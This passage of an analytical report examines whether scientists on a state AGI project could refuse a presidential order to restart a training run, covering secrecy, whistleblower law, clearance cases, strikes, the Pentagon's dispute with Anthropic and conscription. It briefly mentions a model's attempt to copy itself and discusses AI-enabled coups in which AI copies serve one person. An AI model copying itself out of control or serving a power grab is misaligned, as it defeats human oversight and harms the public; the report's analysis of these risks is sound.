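Her clearance lets her see only the information she needs for her task, which is to keep the training run going. A separate team tests what the model does. In the opening case, she would therefore not hear about the model's attempt to copy itself, the board's vote or the president's override. On Wednesday morning she would see only a crashed job and a request to restart it.

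An open override of the board's vote might shock the whole staff into acting together, but under compartmentation perhaps only a dozen people would know that the board had voted. The White House similarly restricted knowledge of the NSA's surveillance program.

Suppose she does find out, and tries to organise a letter like the one that OpenAI's staff signed in 2023. She runs into trouble at each stage:

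1. **Writing it.** The letter has to say what the danger is, which is secret. She must therefore write it on the project's own network, where security officers can read it.
2. **Finding signatories.** She knows her own team. If she asks a stranger what he works on and whether it worries him, he may have a duty to report her.
3. **Showing the count.** With no public list, an engineer in another building cannot see that 40 people have signed.
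4. **Delivering it.** She could go to prison for giving the letter to a newspaper. She can give it to the leaders who issued the order, or send it through the few official channels open to her.

We can estimate the damage with Granovetter's crowd of 100 people, whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. If everyone can see everyone else, all 100 end up refusing. If the project divides them into ten compartments of ten people who can see only one another, at most ten refuse, even though nobody has become more willing to obey. This holds however the project divides them, because only one compartment contains the person who will act first. If the other nine people in that compartment all have thresholds of 2 or higher, she refuses alone.

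In practice, compartments don't fully separate people. Staff share canteens and car parks, and they notice when a colleague looks frightened. Robert Wilson could hold his meeting about the bomb partly because scientists at Los Alamos talked across divisions more freely than Groves wanted. Staff on an AGI project would have some ability to organise if it copied Los Alamos, but very little if it copied the stricter rules Groves set for the other sites.

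### Whom can she tell?

A scientist on the project can lawfully take her concern to an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence agency staff and contractors report an "urgent concern" this way. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, she may go to the committees herself, after giving notice and following instructions for keeping the information secure.

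This route can work. In 2019 an intelligence officer used it to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but lawmakers received it within weeks, and the House impeached Trump that December.

The Act has several gaps for an AI scientist, though. It covers intelligence activities, and a training run at the Energy Department or in a company's data centre might not count as one. It also excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", which is how a president would probably describe his disagreement with the safety board. Three weeks is a long time to wait if the training run itself is the danger. Inspectors general are also easier to remove than they once seemed. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals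 unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Congress may know little about the project. The defence secretary can restrict reporting on the most sensitive military programs to the senior members of the defence committees. Those few legislators could still hold up the project's funding, but they could not tell their colleagues why.

Contractors' staff have weaker protection. The general whistleblower law for contractors excludes those who work for intelligence agencies. Congress gave them separate protection against reprisals in 2018 but left enforcement to the president, who in this case is the person they are complaining about. Another statute forbids agencies from revoking a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure. Anyone who thinks an agency has broken this law can appeal only within the executive branch, because the statute gives no right to sue.

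She would be wise to talk to a lawyer before trying any of this, but she can describe the danger only to a lawyer with clearance, and few lawyers have it.

### What a clearance is worth in court

If a scientist refuses to restart the job, her managers can suspend her clearance without dismissing her, which locks her out of the building and the network that afternoon. The leading case on how she could challenge the suspension is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

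Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record, and dismissed him because every job at the base required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases. The Supreme Court ruled that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not whether the refusal was justified. It held that nobody has a right to a clearance. Agencies are trying to predict what a person might do, and in doubtful cases they should err "on the side of denials", according to the opinion on FindLaw.

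Officials have since read the decision very broadly. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, points out that the case was originally about the powers Congress meant to give one board. The law review symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* also says the decision is frequently misunderstood. But the federal appeals court in Washington has extended it and now generally refuses to hear even constitutional challenges to an agency's judgement of an individual, though it will still consider whether the agency's methods were lawful.

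### Oppenheimer's hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance after giving advice the government did not want. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the program anyway. Oppenheimer kept his clearance and remained a consultant to the Atomic Energy Commission until December 1953, when the Commission suspended his clearance.

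A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. It considered his old associations with Communists and a false story he had told security officers during the war. It also considered his lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI was tapping his phone and passed on what he told his lawyers. Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands.

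The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one to recommend against restoring his clearance. The Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, though it could have ended his access by letting his contract expire the next day. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

Scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, but the laboratory went on building hydrogen bombs. Officials had treated Oppenheimer's technical advice as evidence about whether to trust him, even though he was the most famous physicist in the weapons program. The scientist in our example would have good reason to wonder what officials could do to her.

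### The revocations of 2025

Before 2025, presidents rarely revoked critics' clearances publicly. In 2018 Trump announced that he was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director, and Goldberg notes that commentators thought even this obvious retaliation lay within his nearly unchecked power. In March 2025 he ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Liz Cheney, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). That August, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials, whom she accused of politicising intelligence. One was Vinh Nguyen, a senior NSA data scientist who worked on AI.

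The March list also named Mark Zaid, one of the few lawyers a worried scientist could have called. He has held a clearance for over two decades and represents government whistleblowers, including the officer who complained about Ukraine in 2019. Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop enforcing the revocation against him. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) found that agencies had given Zaid no notice of reasons, no chance to reply and no individual assessment, and that he would probably succeed in showing that they had revoked his clearance because of his clients. The judge could consider this despite *Egan* because Zaid was challenging how the government revoked his clearance, not anyone's assessment of him.

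The government restored the clearance and appealed, but left open whether it might revoke it again for new reasons, according to Foretek (2026), *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*. The appeals court heard the case on 14 May 2026, along with the cases of four law firms that Trump had also targeted. Much of the argument concerned whether courts could review the decision, according to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. There is no public sign that the court has ruled since.

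At that hearing, the government's lawyer said that a president could revoke a clearance because of the holder's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could intervene (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). The only remedies he offered were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. Congress could pass such legislation, since *Egan* was about what a statute allowed, but it would have to do so before the scientist needed the protection.

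Even if Zaid wins, his case would help her only against careless officials. Judge Ali's order still lets agencies revoke a clearance for independent reasons through the ordinary process. A security office that had learned from the case would send her a written statement of reasons and hold a hearing. In the statement, the office would write at length about her parents in Shanghai and leave out her refusal to restart the job. A court that cannot weigh the agency's judgement would have trouble finding the retaliation behind it.

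Recent rulings on jobs and contracts are also mixed. In July 2026 an appeals court held that the CIA must follow its own rules before dismissing officers who had worked on diversity programs, though the officers had no right to keep their jobs (Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*). The government has asked the full court to reconsider. In September the Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and rejected the company's claim of retaliation (Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had found unlawful retaliation in the same dispute.

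Delay may matter more to her than the final ruling. Nearly ten months passed between the order against Zaid and the date his injunction took effect, even though his case was unusually strong. After a similar delay, the training run would probably be finished.

### After she leaves

When a scientist receives a clearance, she signs a lifelong agreement not to disclose classified information. If she has had access to intelligence compartments, she must also submit anything she writes about her work to government reviewers before she publishes it or shows it to an editor.

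Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's conduct during the fall of Saigon without submitting it for prepublication review. The government did not claim that the book contained any secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nevertheless gave the government all his profits from the book, because he had broken his promise to let the agency check it first. Reviewers may remove only classified material, so in principle a scientist could still publish an argument that the project is reckless. But she might have to wait months for permission, and the reviewers would probably remove her evidence.

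If she reveals secrets, she also risks prison. Under the Espionage Act, giving national defence information to someone not entitled to have it carries a sentence of up to ten years, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. Nuclear scientists are also bound by the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nearly all information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Unlike other secrets, this information does not need an official to classify it, and it stays restricted until an official releases it.

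No equivalent law covers AI. The ordinary classification system applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. The scientist may therefore use whatever she knew before she joined, and a private laboratory that independently finds one of the project's ideas may publish it. But a state project's code, results and training methods could all be secret. If Congress created a Restricted Data category for AI, she might be unable to work in her field outside the government.

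Even without one, leaving becomes less attractive. A company that hires her cannot use the best things she has learned, and its lawyers may worry that she will use them by accident. If she wants another classified job, she has reason to leave quietly. The Performance Accountability Council reports that someone already vetted can move within the Pentagon in about two days, but an unresolved security alert can hold up the move indefinitely. A scientist who has just accused the president of recklessness can expect such an alert. Secrecy therefore favours silent resignation, which puts the least pressure on the president.

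In the game of exit and voice, secrecy could lower the value of leaving from 0.5 to −0.2 for a scientist with middling alternatives. She would then have no credible threat to leave, so she would not bother to object. For a star with an excellent outside offer, secrecy might lower the value of leaving from 0.8 to 0.5. She would previously have left without objecting, but now she would have a reason to stay long enough to object first.

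### How secrecy could also strengthen the staff

Clearance requirements also make the project's scientists harder to replace. In the earlier example, where ten scientists demand a six-week halt, the president should yield if the chance of a walkout is above 30 percent, assuming secrecy prevents any exposure. If he must clear new specialists from scratch, the delay from a walkout would be 35 weeks instead of 20, since a Top Secret clearance currently takes about that long. The threshold then falls to 17 percent (6 ÷ 35), lower than the 20 percent in the original example, where the walkout became public.

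He has ways to avoid the clearance queue. Agencies can grant temporary access before an investigation ends, and the Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of the people it covers can start work before a final decision. That estimate rests on incomplete reports from agencies and includes many jobs that involve no secrets. He could also borrow people from the nuclear weapons laboratories, who already have clearances. If they needed ten weeks to learn the system, the threshold would rise to 60 percent (6 ÷ 10). The scientists' leverage would then depend on whether anyone who already had a clearance could do their work.

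Compartmentation can also make a small team very powerful. If only five people are allowed to see how the project recovers a failing run, no colleague can quietly take over from them. They also know and trust one another, so they could easily agree to refuse together.

Finally, it is hard for a secret project to hide the movements of well-known scientists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Outsiders would similarly notice if several well-known AI researchers who had disappeared into government work all began looking for jobs in the same month and refused to say why they had left. An allied government that had lent the project scientists or chips would want an explanation, and so would legislators who had to approve the project's budget.

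Scientists who resign could lawfully get a hearing in Congress. The nondisclosure agreement states that it does not override the laws protecting communications with Congress, and a committee with the right clearances can question a former employee behind closed doors. Without revealing any secret, a departing scientist can tell the committee's chair that she has left and is willing to testify.

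## Can a government make scientists stay and work?

A scientist can resign even if she is barred from telling anyone why. American law gives the president several ways to deter her from leaving, some aimed at her and others at her employer, but very few would force her to do particular work. A draft would come closest, but Congress would have to restore it first.

### Civil servants and soldiers

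Federal regulations let a civil servant resign at any time, choose the date and put her reasons in her official record. She can usually withdraw the resignation before it takes effect, though the agency may refuse if, for example, it has already hired someone else. A resignation set for a later date therefore commits her less firmly than Ellsberg would have advised.

A federally employed scientist cannot legally strike. Under 5 U.S.C. § 7311, nobody who takes part in a strike against the government may hold a federal job, and 18 U.S.C. § 1918 allows a prison sentence of up to a year and a day. If ten scientists stopped work together until the president withdrew his order, prosecutors could call it a strike. They might also call ten simultaneous resignations a strike if the scientists made clear in their letter that they would return once he did.

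A scientist who refuses alone rarely achieves much, but she is in a better legal position than ten who refuse together, who could go to prison. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(9)(D), most agencies may not punish an employee for refusing an order that would require her to break the law. If Congress had given the safety board the power to forbid the run, she could argue that the president's order would require her to do so. The protection does not cover the main intelligence agencies, and her managers could still suspend her clearance.

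Air traffic controllers broke the ban on strikes on 3 August 1981, when about 13,000 of them walked out. Their union wanted higher pay and a shorter week. President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return. About 1,300 did, and he dismissed some 11,345 others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), their employer, could not rehire the dismissed controllers until 1993.

The FAA had prepared for the strike well in advance. It had about 3,000 supervisors direct traffic, alongside some 2,000 controllers who had stayed at work and 900 from the military. It also made airlines cut flights at the busiest airports. Within days airlines were flying roughly three-quarters of their normal schedule, although the FAA took years to rebuild its workforce. An AGI project could protect its main training run in a similar way, by dropping side experiments and moving the remaining staff to the run. The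 project would be in more trouble if the strikers included the only people who knew how to keep the run stable, since there would be no reserve of military specialists to replace them.

Soldiers cannot strike or quit at will. The president can keep them past the end of their contracts, as George W. Bush did with tens of thousands during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. A soldier may refuse an unlawful order, but courts-martial presume that orders are lawful, so she would risk prison to find out whether she was right. In June 2025 the army commissioned four technology executives, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir, as part-time reserve officers. A researcher who accepted such a commission would give the president power over her that he does not have over her civilian colleagues.

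### Contractors' staff

Employees of a private contractor may generally strike, even at a nuclear weapons laboratory. But the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets the president have the attorney general seek a federal court injunction against a strike that would affect a substantial part of an industry and endanger national health or safety. The president must first appoint a board of inquiry. If the court grants the injunction, the staff must stay at work for up to 80 days while the two sides negotiate and the workers vote on the employer's last offer. After that they may strike.

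Truman used this procedure at Oak Ridge in 1948. Carbide and Carbon Chemicals was taking over the laboratory there from Monsanto, and the union representing the laboratory's skilled trades objected to the new terms. A court issued the injunction in March. In June the workers voted overwhelmingly to reject the company's offer, the injunction ended, and the two sides settled within days. The government had gained 80 days without making anyone accept the terms. In the case that opened this report, the training run had already been going for two months, and another 80 days might have been enough to finish it.

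An injunction against a strike does not stop an individual from leaving, because the same Act bars courts from ordering anyone to work without their consent. Under the Act, people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are also not on strike. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of such a danger. A safety board's vote would be unusually good evidence. But the government would reply that Congress meant hazards like gas in a mine, and that an AI system that threatens everybody is not a condition of one workplace.

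Many key scientists would have less protection than this suggests. A scientist who directs other people's work may count as a supervisor, and federal labour law lets a company dismiss supervisors for joining a strike.

### Orders to companies

The president could instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company accept a defence contract and put it ahead of its other work. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, this power covers contracts "other than contracts of employment". He can therefore use it to make an AI company accept an order for a model, but not to make an engineer accept a job building it.

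The exception for employment contracts leaves some room for argument. It appears in the clause on contracts, while a separate clause lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" and does not mention employment. A government lawyer could claim that an engineer's labour is a service, or that a freelance consultant's contract is not an employment contract. Either claim would run up against the Thirteenth Amendment's ban on involuntary servitude, and neither seems likely to make a determined person keep working.

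The original Defense Production Act of 1950 also gave the president powers to settle labour disputes and requisition property, but Congress let both lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The Defense Production Act is in force, but only through temporary extensions. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended it several times, most recently in the stopgap funding law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). That law keeps the Act in force until 11 December (ASA, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, 2026). In October Trump used the Act's financing powers to support oil production (Reuters, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

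A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would limit the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no matching bill in the Senate as of August. Even if the House bill passed, a president in a race for AGI could probably declare a national emergency to use the power.

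The president also has an older power to seize factories. The U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* lets him place compulsory orders for articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the owner refuses, he may take over the plant, and the executives responsible face up to three years in prison. A trained model probably doesn't count as an "article". Even if it did, the president would get the building and the computers, but the statute wouldn't require the staff to stay, and laws on employment standards would still protect them.

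### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

The government's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the best recent test of what pressure on a company can achieve. The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it demanded to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in its court petition, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

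On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the end of that week to agree. Hegseth threatened to cancel the company's contract, worth up to $200 million, and to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because Hegseth was calling Claude both a danger to national security and essential to it.

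About an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two procurement laws. The government has not publicly issued an order under the Defense Production Act, and such an order might have failed. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it had never supplied a Claude without those limits. If making one required retraining the model, the company would also have needed engineers willing to do it.

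Because the Pentagon had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which ruled differently. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's speech. She wrote that the officials had acted on "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

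On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic built restrictions into Claude, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might use its control over the model's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

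The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in their work for the department (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The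 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

The government has punished Anthropic for nine months without obtaining an unrestricted Claude. It could do without it because other companies accepted its terms. If a state AGI project depended on one company, blacklisting that company would also damage the project, and the president would have more reason to try using the Defense Production Act.

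### How pressure on a company reaches its staff

None of Hegseth's threats was aimed at engineers, but they could affect engineers in several ways, most directly through their managers. Engineers who threaten to leave unless their company refuses a Pentagon order are asking it to risk what happened to Anthropic. Google's managers had seen that example when they signed their own agreement with the Pentagon two months later. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

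The threat of a blacklist also sets employees against one another. Many own shares in the company, and a blacklist could lower the shares' value, so these employees would have a reason to ask the few objectors to keep quiet. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff's shares were instead a reason to act together.

A government can also make it harder for scientists to quit by blacklisting a company they might join. If contractors had to abandon Anthropic, it might hire fewer people, leaving fewer jobs for researchers who want to avoid unrestricted military work.

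The appeals court's reasoning might eventually extend to refusals by staff. Katsas accepted that a supplier can be a risk because it may stop its product from doing what the military wants, whatever the supplier's motives. The Pentagon could try the same argument against a company whose engineers have promised not to maintain a model for certain uses. That argument would be weaker, because declining to repair something is different from building a restriction into it. But a cautious company might act before a court decides, by asking job applicants what they think of military work and giving sensitive contracts to people who have never signed a petition.

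### Could Congress draft them?

The government has had no power to draft anyone since July 1973. Men aged 18 to 25 must still register with the Selective Service System, and registration is due to become automatic in December 2026. Before the government could draft AI scientists, Congress would have to restore the power to call people up, extend it to women and older men, since many key scientists are over 25, and allow call-ups by occupation. Selective Service plans to deliver its first ordinary recruits 193 days after Congress acts. The disputed training run would probably be over by then, so a president who wanted to use a draft against a walkout would need the law in place beforehand.

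In 1950, when the military was short of doctors for the Korean War, Congress made physicians, dentists and related specialists liable to be drafted up to the age of 50. The draft first took men who had avoided service in the Second World War because the government was paying for their training or had let them finish it. A standby plan for drafting health workers still exists, but activating it would also require a new law. Congress could write a similar law for AI scientists, and might find it easier to justify for those whose research the government had funded.

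The army could not always make a drafted doctor do what it wanted. Howard Levy, a dermatologist called up in 1965, stayed in his post but refused an order to train Special Forces medics in dermatology for Vietnam, because he thought they would misuse medicine for military ends. He had also urged other soldiers not to fight. A court-martial sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1974, but he never gave the training.

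The Manhattan Project used the draft more successfully. From 1943 the army picked out machinists, chemists and science students from the men it had already drafted and put them in a Special Engineer Detachment. By the end of the war these soldiers made up about half the staff at Los Alamos. They lived in barracks and earned a soldier's pay while working beside much better-paid civilians. They did a lot of essential technical work, but most of it was led by civilians who had chosen to come, such as Bacher.

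The wartime government preferred to restrict where civilian workers could go next. Under rules issued in 1943, workers in essential industries could not move to better-paid essential jobs without a certificate of release. They could still quit, but other employers could not immediately hire them. In December 1944 James Byrnes, who was in charge of war mobilisation, went further and told draft boards to call up men under 38 who left essential jobs. A modern version of the hiring restriction would work well against AI staff. If the government controlled most of the country's computing power, it could forbid the few other laboratories to hire anyone who had left the project.

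Roosevelt wanted a general power to assign civilians to jobs, and in early 1945 the House passed a bill that would have kept men aged 18 to 45 in essential work. Trade unions and business groups opposed it, and the Senate rejected the final version on 3 April by 46 votes to 29. Congress refused to compel civilian work even though the country was fighting Germany and Japan and had already conscripted millions of men. A president would probably find it harder to get such a law for an AGI race that most voters could not see.

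### What the Thirteenth Amendment forbids

The Thirteenth Amendment bans slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in practice punished labourers for quitting after taking an advance on their wages. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), it struck down a similar Florida law and described the right to change employers as the general defence against oppressive work. Under these decisions, if a scientist quits after taking a large signing bonus, the project can sue her for the money but cannot have her arrested for leaving.

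The Court has also made exceptions for duties that citizens owe the state. In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), it let Florida require men to work on the roads for several days a year. Two years later it rejected the claim that a military draft was involuntary servitude. The government can therefore draft scientists into the army, and the army can assign them to a laboratory, as it did at Los Alamos.

The government's legal power to draft scientists into a civilian laboratory is less certain. Lower courts have allowed it to assign conscientious objectors to civilian work, but that work replaced military service they already owed. Courts would have to decide whether the same reasoning covers a law that conscripts people directly into a company's data centre. The government could avoid the question by putting the scientists in the military, which Rabi and Bacher refused to accept in 1943.

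### Visas

A foreign researcher on a temporary work visa can resign like anyone else. But if she holds a common skilled-worker visa, such as an H-1B or O-1, she then has at most 60 days to find another employer to sponsor her, change her status or leave the country. If her children are at school and she has waited years for a green card, she has more to lose by resigning than her American colleagues do.

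This pressure would matter most in a company working under government orders, where some jobs need no clearance. It gives a foreign scientist more to lose by resigning, but it doesn't make her work harder. It can backfire if she goes home and takes her skills to a rival.

The United States kept the Chinese rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in the country for five years without getting any military research from him, and then sent him to a rival. Qian had worked for the American military during the Second World War and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance over alleged Communist ties. When he tried to go home, officials stopped him because of what he knew, but they didn't let him do secret work either. By 1955, when they sent him to China, he had good reason to resent the United States. He went on to lead the development of China's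 missiles.

### States with fewer limits

China's current controls are on travel. In early 2025 officials reportedly advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and some staff at the AI company DeepSeek reportedly had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 officials reportedly stopped two founders of Manus, an AI company that Meta had bought, from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the sale. A researcher who cannot go abroad can still resign and join another Chinese company. But if she objects to state policy, she has lost her best alternative, which is to work abroad, because every Chinese company must obey that policy.

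The Soviet Union went much further. From about 1930 its secret police put arrested engineers to work in prison design offices, which inmates called *sharashkas*. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, designed the Tu-2 bomber with his team while in prison. Vladimir Petlyakov's group, also prisoners, designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2, of which Soviet factories built about 11,000. The police fed these men far better than camp prisoners and released many of them after a successful design.

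Pyotr Kapitsa was not free either, but he had more room to bargain. In 1934, after he had worked in Cambridge for 13 years, he visited home and the Soviet government refused to let him go back. He did little physics until the government had built him an institute and bought his equipment from Cambridge. He then discovered superfluidity, the ability of very cold helium to flow without friction, which later won him a Nobel Prize. In 1939 he persuaded the government to release the physicist Lev Landau from prison into his care.

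In 1945 Stalin put Kapitsa on the committee for the Soviet atomic bomb, under the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria. Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria did not understand the science, and asked to leave. Stalin agreed. The following year Kapitsa lost his institute and retreated to his country house, where he did experiments in an outbuilding until after Stalin's death. He seems to have objected more to how Beria ran the project than to the bomb itself. The project went on without him and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

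Iraqi security officers arrested the chemist Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior adviser to the country's atomic energy commission, in December 1979 and tortured him for weeks. Saddam Hussein's half-brother later asked him to help build a nuclear weapon, and he refused. He spent about 11 years in prison, mostly in solitary confinement, and escaped during the 1991 Gulf War.

The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar protested against al-Shahristani's arrest, and the security services detained him too. After about 20 months Jafar agreed to work, and he led the Iraqi nuclear weapons program through the 1980s without al-Shahristani. The program had still not produced a bomb when the Gulf War began, partly because enriching uranium was difficult and the program was badly managed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that regimes that bully their scientists tend to ruin the professional habits such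 projects depend on.

### Does forced research work?

The Soviet aircraft are evidence that prisoners can do excellent technical work and that compulsion does not always fail. The designers had strong reasons to try. They could win their release, many wanted to help their country against Germany, and they loved designing aircraft. Their jailers could also check the result by testing whether a bomber reached the required speed.

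It is harder to show that the prisoners produced more than they would have if free. Tupolev was already a great designer before his arrest. In 1938 the police shot the head of the leading Soviet rocket institute and his chief engineer. Sergei Korolev, who later ran the Soviet space program, spent months in a Siberian labour camp and nearly died before the police moved him to a prison design office. He was a free man when he launched the first satellite in 1957. The successes of the *sharashkas* should be weighed against the work lost because of the arrests.

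Fear also made Soviet managers cautious. Their physicists had their own bomb design, which was lighter and more powerful than the American one, but for the first test they built a copy of the Nagasaki bomb from stolen plans because they knew it would work. Beria could use the plans to check his scientists' answers, which he could not have judged himself. A state trying to be first to AGI would have no finished rival design to compare with its own.

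Suppose a new law drafts the specialist who can diagnose a serious fault in a training run in half a day, and the army orders her to stay. Her replacement would need three days. If she also takes three days over each of eight faults, the run finishes 20 days late, just as if she had left, and nobody else on the project may know enough to prove that she could have been quicker. She may not even be doing it deliberately, since tired and resentful people miss things. Clark and colleagues count working less as a kind of exit, so a government that stops her from leaving may still lose much of what she had to offer.

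A scientist who deliberately worked slowly and hid it would be committing sabotage. This would also be a poor safeguard, because the president would not know that anyone objected and so would have no reason to reconsider, and her colleagues could not join a protest they did not know about.

Forcing scientists to work could do more harm by making them less candid than by reducing their effort. Stalin's police might accuse an engineer of wrecking after a failed test, so he had good reason to hide early signs of trouble. A conscripted scientist who noticed a model behaving strangely would have a similar reason to say nothing, particularly if the last person to report a problem had been court-martialled. The president would hear fewer objections and might take this as a sign that the system was safe.

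Compulsion therefore works better for some tasks than for others. An officer can order a scientist to restart a crashed job and see at once whether she has done it, but he cannot make her notice that a graph looks slightly wrong, or mention it if she does.

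## Does the leverage last once AI systems do the research?

If an AI system can notice that a graph looks slightly wrong, the president doesn't have to rely on a resentful scientist to mention it and can let her resign. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe the same change for whole governments in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that even dictators have always needed other people's cooperation: soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running. Advanced AI could do this work instead, and whoever controls it could make it loyal to one person.

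### From a state to a laboratory

The argument applies to a state AGI project in stages:

1. At first the president needs hundreds of people to write code, run experiments, watch the training run and decide what to try next. Several groups among them could stop the run by refusing.
2. AI systems take over the coding and the routine experiments. The president no longer needs the consent of the people who did that work, but he still needs those who direct it.
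3. AI systems learn to choose experiments and diagnose faults. He now needs only a few people to instruct them and keep the data centres running, and he can pick those people for their loyalty.
4. The remaining scientists can still object, but the run continues whether they stay or leave.

The replacements also differ from newly hired staff because they are copies of one model. People in Granovetter's crowds had different thresholds for joining in, but thousands of copies with the same training and instructions would probably nearly all refuse an order or nearly all obey it. Whoever controls their training can influence which they do.

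A laboratory could stop depending on human workers long before an army does. AI companies are working hard to automate their own research, most of which takes place on computers. Scientists might therefore lose their power to refuse while soldiers and officials still have theirs.

### What the companies have measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development its model Claude does. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how people and AI systems did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. The scale, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement.

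Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading, or level AL4, means that AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In more than 90 percent of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic supplied the records and used its own model as the judge, so these figures need outside confirmation. They are also shares of all work, so they don't show whether people kept the tasks that matter most.

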